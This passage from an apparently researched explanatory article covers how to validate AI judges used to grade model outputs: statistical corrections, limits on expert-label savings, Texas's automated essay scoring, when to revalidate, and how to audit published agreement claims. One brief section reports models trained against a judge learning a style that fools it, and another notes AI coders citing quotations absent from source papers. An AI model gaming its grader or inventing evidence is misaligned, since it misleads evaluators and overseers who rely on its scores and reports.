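| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made the estimate much worse than no correction at all, and the interval did not reflect the error. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction gave an estimate of −21.8 points. Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, which used labels from both models, gave the correct direction, but it overestimated Gemma's lead by about ten points.

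A team could have foreseen the problem from the judges' J values. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The first value is so close to guessing that no method could have been expected to work well, and the difference between the two values is too large to be due to chance. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval.

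But passing this check doesn't guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference put the difference at less than one point.

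To check whether models can share the judge's error rates, a team needs expert labels on each model's answers, which are the labels it hoped to avoid collecting. Fiedler suggests checking the models separately first and sharing error rates in later evaluations only if they prove stable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends this idea to groups of answers on which the judge performs differently. For example, a team might estimate separate error rates for short and long answers, though each group then needs enough labels of its own.

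A weak judge can reverse a ranking even if it doesn't favour any model's style. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for questions with two possible answers, graded by comparing each model's answers with the judge's. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model Y gets those 80 right and 15 more. X matches the judge on 95 questions, the 80 they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong. Y matches it on only 85, because they both get just 5 wrong. Y is the better model but scores lower, because it loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

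Real models fit this pattern only approximately, but closely enough to affect rankings. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on a large multiple-choice exam, the ranking changed considerably, although 79% of the judge's own answers were correct. They also show that a judge that agrees with experts on 95% of answers can raise or lower a model's score by up to five percentage points. Without further information about its mistakes, such a judge can reliably rank only models whose true scores are more than ten points apart.

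### How much expert labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any unbiased method can gain from a judge. If the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate, a team needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge, however many judge labels it collects.

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's labels and the experts'. With unlimited judge labels, each expert label can do the work of at most

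1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's pass rate. The formula then gives at most 2.

To see why, consider a model that passes 90% of the time and a judge that is right 90% of the time. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model does, so estimating how often the judge is wrong takes about as many labels as counting the model's failures directly. How much the judge helps depends on the mistakes it makes:

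| Judge's mistakes, on 10% of all answers | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|
| Fails some good answers, never passes a bad one | 180 |
| Makes equal numbers of both mistakes | 125 |
| Passes every bad answer | 100 |

In the last row, the judge passes everything, so it adds no information despite agreeing with the experts on 90% of answers.

In practice, using a judge often saves little human labeling. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that look up documents before answering, added 5,000 labels from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human ones. The interval for one success rate narrowed from 0.094 to 0.080, about as much as it would have with 76 more human labels. The paper attributes the small gain to the judge's high rate of false passes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If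 each side wins about half the time, combining 100 human votes with such a judge gives an estimate about as precise as 116 human votes alone would.

The theorem doesn't cover every use of a judge. Checking an answer can be much easier than writing it, as when a rubric asks whether a medical answer mentions calling an ambulance. If a model passes only 60% of the time and the judge is right 95% of the time, the limit of one half doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could, at best, reduce the number of expert labels needed to an eighth. In the running example, the judge is right on 87% of answers and the model passes 70%, but 200 expert labels plus the judge are worth only about 380 expert labels alone.

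The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. Progress in AI doesn't remove it, because the models being graded improve along with the judges. Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

A team may be able to improve on this by using the judge only where it is likely to be right, but people then have to grade the remaining answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 will decide as people do, and uses GPT-5.2's labels only for those. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can introduce a new bias. If it abstains mostly on difficult answers and the team leaves these out, every model will look better than it is, and models with many difficult answers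 will gain the most.

### Sending uncertain answers to people in Texas

Texas uses a validated automated judge to score written answers in its school tests. In spring 2024, the state's reading and language tests produced 9,690,388 written responses to 16 short-answer questions and eight essay questions, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The judge is a scoring engine rather than a chatbot. It uses measures of grammar, spelling, organization and meaning, and its developers trained it on responses that people had scored.

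The engine scored every response, and the system then sent some of them to people for one of three reasons:

| Reason for sending a response to people | Responses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Engine's confidence was low | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

When a person scored a response, that score became the final one. The scorers didn't see the engine's score, so they couldn't simply accept it. Two people read each essay, and an expert settled any difference of more than one point. A quarter of the short answers that people scored also had a second reader.

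To measure confidence, the developers trained a separate model to predict whether the engine's score would match the final human score. They planned to send people the 10% of responses whose scores were least likely to match. The actual share was higher because they retrained the engine a few days after testing closed, and both versions flagged responses.

The results for short answers show that the confidence model did identify difficult cases:

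| Short answers | Two people gave the same score | Engine matched the final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence responses | 78.9% | 72.5% |

People also agreed less on the low-confidence answers, but the engine's agreement with human scores fell much more. If low-confidence answers were about as common in the random sample as in the full set, the engine matched the human score on about 90% of the other answers. For essays, the weighted kappa between engine and final human scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 in the random sample, depending on the question and trait, but from 0.38 to 0.76 for low-confidence responses.

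The random check is essential because it can find mistakes that the engine makes with high confidence. If people checked only low-confidence responses, they would never find these mistakes and couldn't estimate the engine's overall accuracy. Texas also used the random sample to retrain the engine on answers to the current test instead of answers from earlier trials. The engine then scored every response again. Staff reviewed its agreement with human scorers daily during the testing period, and the developers also compared agreement across groups of students.

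An important gap in the design is that no person checked the automatic zeros. About 10% of essays received one, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or had copied at least 80% of their text from the test materials. The random check seems to have skipped these essays too, since it covered 9.0% of all essays, which is 10% of those left after the automatic zeros. Most of the zeros were probably deserved, but checking a small random sample would have shown how many weren't.

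A team that uses an AI judge can copy most of this design. It needs a confidence measure tested against expert labels, since a language model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. It also has to estimate the pass rate from the random sample alone, because including the low-confidence answers would overrepresent difficult cases, just as adding failures to a gold set does.

### When to repeat the tests

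A validation applies to a particular judge, rubric and type of answer. What a team needs to repeat depends on which of these has changed.

| Change | Expert consistency | Judge fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or instructions | No need to repeat | Run the new judge on the existing held-out labels |
| Answers from new models, or in a new subject or language | Repeat on a sample of the new answers | Repeat on the same sample |
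| Changed rubric | Repeat for every criterion whose meaning changed | Repeat with the new labels |
| Models trained to score well with the judge | Repeat if the answers raise questions that the rubric doesn't settle | Repeat with new labels on the trained models' answers |

Replacing the judge is the change that takes the least work, because the experts' labels remain valid. Fiedler notes that a team need only run the new judge on the answers that experts have already labelled. But if the team used those labels to choose or improve the new judge, it needs new ones. It should also regrade old answers before comparing them with new ones, or a change of judge may look like a change in the models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) says that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than choices between two answers when the judge changes.

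New kinds of answers can affect both tests. A judge may grade them less accurately, and experts may find that the rubric doesn't cover behavior that older models never showed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) study whether judges trained on one generation of answers can still grade answers from newer models and answers to unfamiliar questions.

Even if nothing has obviously changed, a team should have experts label a random sample at regular intervals. The sample has to contain enough bad answers to reveal a drop in specificity. With 50 bad answers and a specificity of 0.8, the margin of error is about ±11 points, which is small enough to notice a fall to 0.6. Finding 50 bad answers requires labeling about 170 answers if 30% are bad, or about 1,000 if only 5% are.

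Training a model against the judge is the most serious change, because training rewards any answer the judge passes, including bad answers it passes by mistake. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge passes 62% of the answers. After training, 60% of the answers are still good, but the model has learned a style that lowers the judge's specificity to 0.5, so the judge passes 74%. If the team corrects both figures with the old error rates, it will report a false improvement from 60% to 77%.

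Experts therefore have to label the trained model's own answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) limits this work when a team only wants to know whether an update has made a model worse. Experts label only the cases where the old and new versions give different outputs, since identical outputs can't affect the comparison. A judge can help choose which of these to label first, as long as every case has some minimum chance of being chosen and the team chooses each case before anyone sees the expert's label for it. The guarantee then holds even if the judge is outdated or biased, because a bad judge may waste the experts' time without changing the result. The method saves the most work on tasks with short, fixed answers, since two versions of a model rarely write the same long answer word for word.

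## Checking someone else's claim that a judge has been validated

Suppose a company announces that its automated judge "agrees with experts 90% of the time". A reader can check the claim by asking six questions, in this order. Good answers to later questions can't make up for a missing answer to an earlier one, because the judge's score means little until the reader knows whose decisions the judge reproduces.

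| Question | What a reader can't conclude without an answer |
|---|---|
| Who were the experts, and how many labelled each case? | That the judge can stand in for the profession named in the claim |
| Did they work without seeing one another's labels or the judge's? | That the rubric is clear enough for experts to apply consistently |
| Which agreement measure does the claim use, and how wide is the interval? | That agreement is better than chance, or that it meets a target |
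| Which label did the judge have to match? | That the judge does as well as another expert would |
| Did the developers use the test cases for anything else? | That the judge will do as well on new answers |
| Does the claim concern single labels, averages or rankings? | That the scores are good enough for their intended use |

### Answering the questions from published figures

"Experts" can mean many kinds of people. According to Caban, whose survey of agreement figures is described below, 40 contractors ranked AI outputs for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on training language models with human ratings. They agreed with one another 72–77% of the time. A judge that matched them would predict the preferences of hired labellers, which may differ from those of a physician or a lawyer.

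Phrases such as "experts reviewed the judge's decisions" often mean that the experts saw those decisions before making their own. If the judge is wrong on 20% of cases, and reviewers notice half of its mistakes and never overturn a correct decision, they will confirm 90% of its labels. A company can then truthfully advertise 90% agreement even though the judge is right on only 80% of cases.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the share of each label. On Emergence WebVoyager, a test of AI agents that browse the web, annotators agreed on 95.9% of outcomes. Kappa would be 0.92 if each annotator marked half the attempts as successes, but 0.30 if each marked 97% as successes. For the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, measured kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

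If a paper gives no interval, a reader can often work out a rough one from the number of cases. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge matched all 41 of the scientists' verdicts. A judge that was wrong 8% of the time would still match all 41 about once in 30 attempts, so the perfect result rules out only error rates above about 9%.

Other published numbers can also help estimate a missing figure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduce AI benchmarks, and used GPT-4o mini to pick out eligible papers from 2,189 candidates. On 50 papers that people had labelled, the model's F1 was 84%. The main danger in screening is missing eligible papers, and F1 alone doesn't show how many were missed. But the model let 522 papers through and human reviewers kept 445 of them, so its precision was at least about 85%. With an F1 of 84%, its recall can then be at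 most about 83%. If the 50 papers were typical, the screening missed at least about a sixth of the eligible papers. This estimate is rough, but it puts a number on the paper's own warning that the screening may have missed some.

A reader should also check what the experts labelled. WebArena Verified, a corrected version of a popular test for web agents, reports a kappa of 0.83 between pairs of annotators, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.85. Caban praises the reporting but points out that the annotators labelled whether tasks were ambiguous and which category they belonged to. They didn't label whether agents had completed the tasks, so the figure can't support a judge of task completion.

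The most useful detail about the test set is how many versions of the judge the developers ran on it. Publishing a gold set online creates another risk, because the judge's underlying AI model may have been trained on the expert labels even if the developers never tuned on them. Bean and colleagues recommend testing benchmarks for this contamination and keeping some items private, and the same precautions make sense for a gold set.

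A judge's good result on someone else's test set is weak evidence that it will apply a new rubric well. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges' rankings changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

The last question often shows that the validation doesn't match the headline claim. For example, Forum AI's validation of its news judge answers most of the first five questions, but it mainly measures agreement on single labels, while the company's publicity relies on averages and comparisons between chatbots.

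### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google outlined in October 2026. Teams first run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable. They then compare its decisions with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure because a lenient judge can seem accurate when most answers are good. Finally, they use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two different models grade the same output.

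The second part is a test of judge fidelity. Lagonsin's account mentions neither a check that the experts agree with one another nor a held-out test set. In Google's documentation for software developers, the guide to expert judges described earlier explains how to measure agreement between experts, and Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* includes instructions to refine the judge until it matches human verdicts and then test it on new inputs. A team that followed only the October guidance could tune a judge to match experts who disagree.

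The stability check is a useful addition because it is easy to run and needs no experts. Google treats large variation between runs as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. But small variation doesn't show that the rubric is clear, since a judge can interpret a vague criterion the same way every time.

Google suggests that agreement between different models can help teams notice when grading gets worse, without immediate human review. This works if only one model changes, but it works poorly if the models share mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases, and about 6% of those shared labels are wrong. If half of each judge's errors are on cases the other also gets wrong, they agree more often, on 80% of cases, but 12.5% of the shared labels are wrong.

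*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two accurate judges will also give similar labels, so a team needs some expert labels to find out whether the judges share mistakes or are both right.

### How often papers leave out agreement figures

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents and related topics, such as AI judges and safety ratings. For each, he recorded which agreement measure it reported and whether the measure suited the number of raters and the type of label.

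| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement measure | 26 |
| Raw agreement only | 5 |
| A chance-corrected measure that doesn't suit the design | 11 |
| A suitable measure, but no threshold or reason for choosing it | 2 |
| A suitable measure with both | 11 |

Caban's main finding is that 26 papers (47%) report no chance-corrected statistic. Five more report only raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, so the correct total is 31 (56%). Another 13 have unsuitable or incomplete reporting, which brings the share with some fault to 80%.

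These percentages don't describe the field as a whole, because Caban chose the papers for their prominence and relevance within nine categories. He defined one category as benchmarks that report formal agreement, and it supplied nine of the 11 papers with no fault. Only two of the 44 papers in the other categories had no fault. If he had included twice as many papers from the formal-agreement category, or none, the 80% would have been quite different.

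Five of the 55 papers, including James's guide to agreement measures, had no ratings of their own, so they had no agreement to report. Of the other 50, 26 (52%) lack a chance-corrected figure, and 78% have some fault.

Several other papers that report no agreement figure describe benchmarks that grade agents with a fixed rule, such as running a program's tests. Caban acknowledges that agreement between raters is undefined for such a rule but still counts these papers as failures. He has a point, because a rule also needs checking against people. One study he cites tested a rule that searched the output for the expected text. Such a rule would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as a correct answer about France. Two people agreed on whether agents had succeeded with a kappa of 0.84, but the rule's kappa with each of them was only 0.05.

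The mismatches also vary in seriousness. Four papers applied an agreement measure to repeated runs of one AI model, which measures the model's consistency but not its agreement with any other rater. Five used an unweighted measure on ordered or three-way scales, which is less likely to mislead a reader because it often makes agreement look worse than it is.

Caban coded all the papers himself, and no second person checked his decisions. Instead, three AI models from different companies coded the full texts without seeing his codes. The four raters mostly agreed on which measure each paper reported (alpha 0.83). They agreed less on whether a paper used its measure properly. Alpha for that question was 0.55, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban proposes for exploratory work, and the raters' estimates of the share of papers with a fault ranged from 61% to 84%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations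 that the AI models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

Caban reports all this and bases his argument on the count of missing figures, which the raters could reproduce. The survey is good evidence that well-known papers often omit agreement figures, but it would take a random sample of papers to show how often the field as a whole omits them.

### Do losses of validity multiply?

A judge is only one part of many evaluations. In some tests of AI agents, one AI model writes the tasks, another plays the user, and a third grades the result. Caban proposes that the validity of the final score is at most the product of the validity of the three stages. If the tasks preserve 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the judge 75%, the score preserves at most

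0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Three stages that each seem acceptable would thus produce a score that is mostly invalid. This holds if validity means the share of test cases that a stage handles properly and the stages fail independently. Out of 1,000 cases, 700 would then have sound tasks, 560 of those would also have a realistic user, and the judge would grade 420 of those correctly.

But failures may overlap, for instance because complicated tasks cause problems at every stage. If all the badly simulated and wrongly graded cases are among the 300 with unsound tasks, 700 cases remain valid. If the failures never overlap, only 250 do. The share of valid cases could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 70%, and the product is not an upper limit. Caban discusses dependence between stages only as a reason why validity might be lower than his formula implies.

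Errors can also cancel out in an average. If overly easy tasks raise an agent's pass rate by ten points and a harsh judge lowers it by ten, the reported rate is correct. This is unreliable, since the next agent may benefit less from the easy tasks.

The three numbers also measure different things. Caban defines the first by how closely the tasks match an ideal set, the second as an intraclass correlation, and the third as a kappa or alpha. Multiplying them would be exactly right if all three were correlations and each stage added noise unrelated to the earlier stages, but the product of a mixture has no clear meaning. Kappa also changes with the share of failures. The equally careful raters described earlier had a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced sample but 0.31 when failures were rare. With the other two stages at 0.70 and 0.80, the product would be 0.39 on the first sample and 0.17 on the second.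 Caban recommends redesigning any evaluation that scores 0.30 or less, so the recommendation would apply only to the evaluation on the second sample.

Caban says the formula is a heuristic, not a proved theorem. He doesn't calculate the product for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examines, because none has a usable figure for the grading stage. The 42% is an illustration, and quoting it as a finding about AI evaluation would be a mistake.

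His more basic advice, to ask for evidence about every stage, is sound. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, agents that did nothing passed the airline tasks 38% of the time, a problem that a better judge would not have fixed.

### Evidence beyond agreement

A reader with full answers to all six questions still doesn't know whether the rubric describes the quality named in the claim, whether another panel would reach the same decisions, or whether high scores lead to good outcomes.

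Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, explains that agreement with human markers, by itself, supports only the claim that software predicts the marks people would give. (She isn't the Williamson who co-wrote the 2012 rules for essay-scoring software.) Developers might also claim that their software complements human markers, replicates how they mark, or improves on them. Agreement doesn't support those claims, because software can arrive at the same marks by a completely different route. For example, it might ignore the second half of every answer. A team could check for this by replacing the second half of some good answers with nonsense and seeing whether the marks fall.

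To find out whether the rubric captures the right quality, a team can start by asking specialists who didn't write it to list what a good answer needs, then look for anything the criteria omit. The choice of questions matters too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

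The team can then compare the judge's scores with other measurements. The scores should correlate with different measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and much less with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. For a judge of medical advice, scores should rise with the number of correct recommendations a pharmacist finds in an answer. Among answers the pharmacist rates equally, scores shouldn't rise with length.

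Some of this evidence requires no new expert labels. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a judge's overall verdict can be explained by its scores on the individual criteria. If the scores explain little, the verdict must depend on something outside the rubric, or on noise. The paper also checks whether the judge scores separate criteria separately. If its scores for accuracy and tone are almost identical across thousands of answers, it probably isn't grading two qualities. An outsider can run both checks whenever a developer publishes the scores for each criterion.

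To find out whether another panel would agree, the developers would have to recruit a second group separately, give it only the written rubric, and have it label the same cases. If experts agree with members of their own panel on 85% of cases but with members of the other panel on only 75%, each group has probably developed its own interpretation that isn't in the rubric, and the judge has learned one of them.

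Showing that high scores lead to good outcomes requires data from outside the evaluation. For exams, researchers can check whether grades predict success in later study or work. For medical advice, they could randomly assign people to read high-scoring or low-scoring answers and measure how many then choose a safe dose. If the two groups do equally well, the judge may be reproducing the experts' decisions about something that doesn't affect patients. Such studies are slow. Outcomes also depend on much besides the answer, so a weak relationship between scores and outcomes doesn't prove that the rubric is wrong.

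Fairness needs evidence beyond high overall agreement with human markers. Williamson notes that two human markers differ mainly through individual habits, whereas software may differ from all of them in the same direction. If it penalizes spelling more than people do, it will lower the marks of some groups of students more than others, even when overall agreement is high. Williamson's simple check compares the average gap between automated and human marks across groups. A second version compares only students whose true scores are equal.

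Benchmark developers often provide little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 benchmarks from six leading AI conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 35.2% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, and only 17.1% used an AI judge.

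These figures are approximate, because two reviewers often read the same paper differently. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, the average kappa was 0.52, which for a yes-or-no question means agreement on about 76% of papers. Random errors at that rate would hardly change a figure near 50%, but they could greatly inflate a small one such as the 16%. The 16% is probably more reliable than the average kappa suggests, because a reviewer only has to look for a statistical test in the paper.

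How much of this evidence a reader should demand depends on what the judge decides. According to Williamson, specialists widely agree that software needs much stronger evidence behind it when it is the only marker than when it checks human marks. Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker in regulated qualifications, though it encourages research on using AI to check marking. Texas, by contrast, lets its scoring engine decide most marks. A developer comparing two drafts of a chatbot can reasonably rely on good results from both tests, but a school or hospital that lets a judge make final decisions should also ask for evidence about outcomes and fairness.
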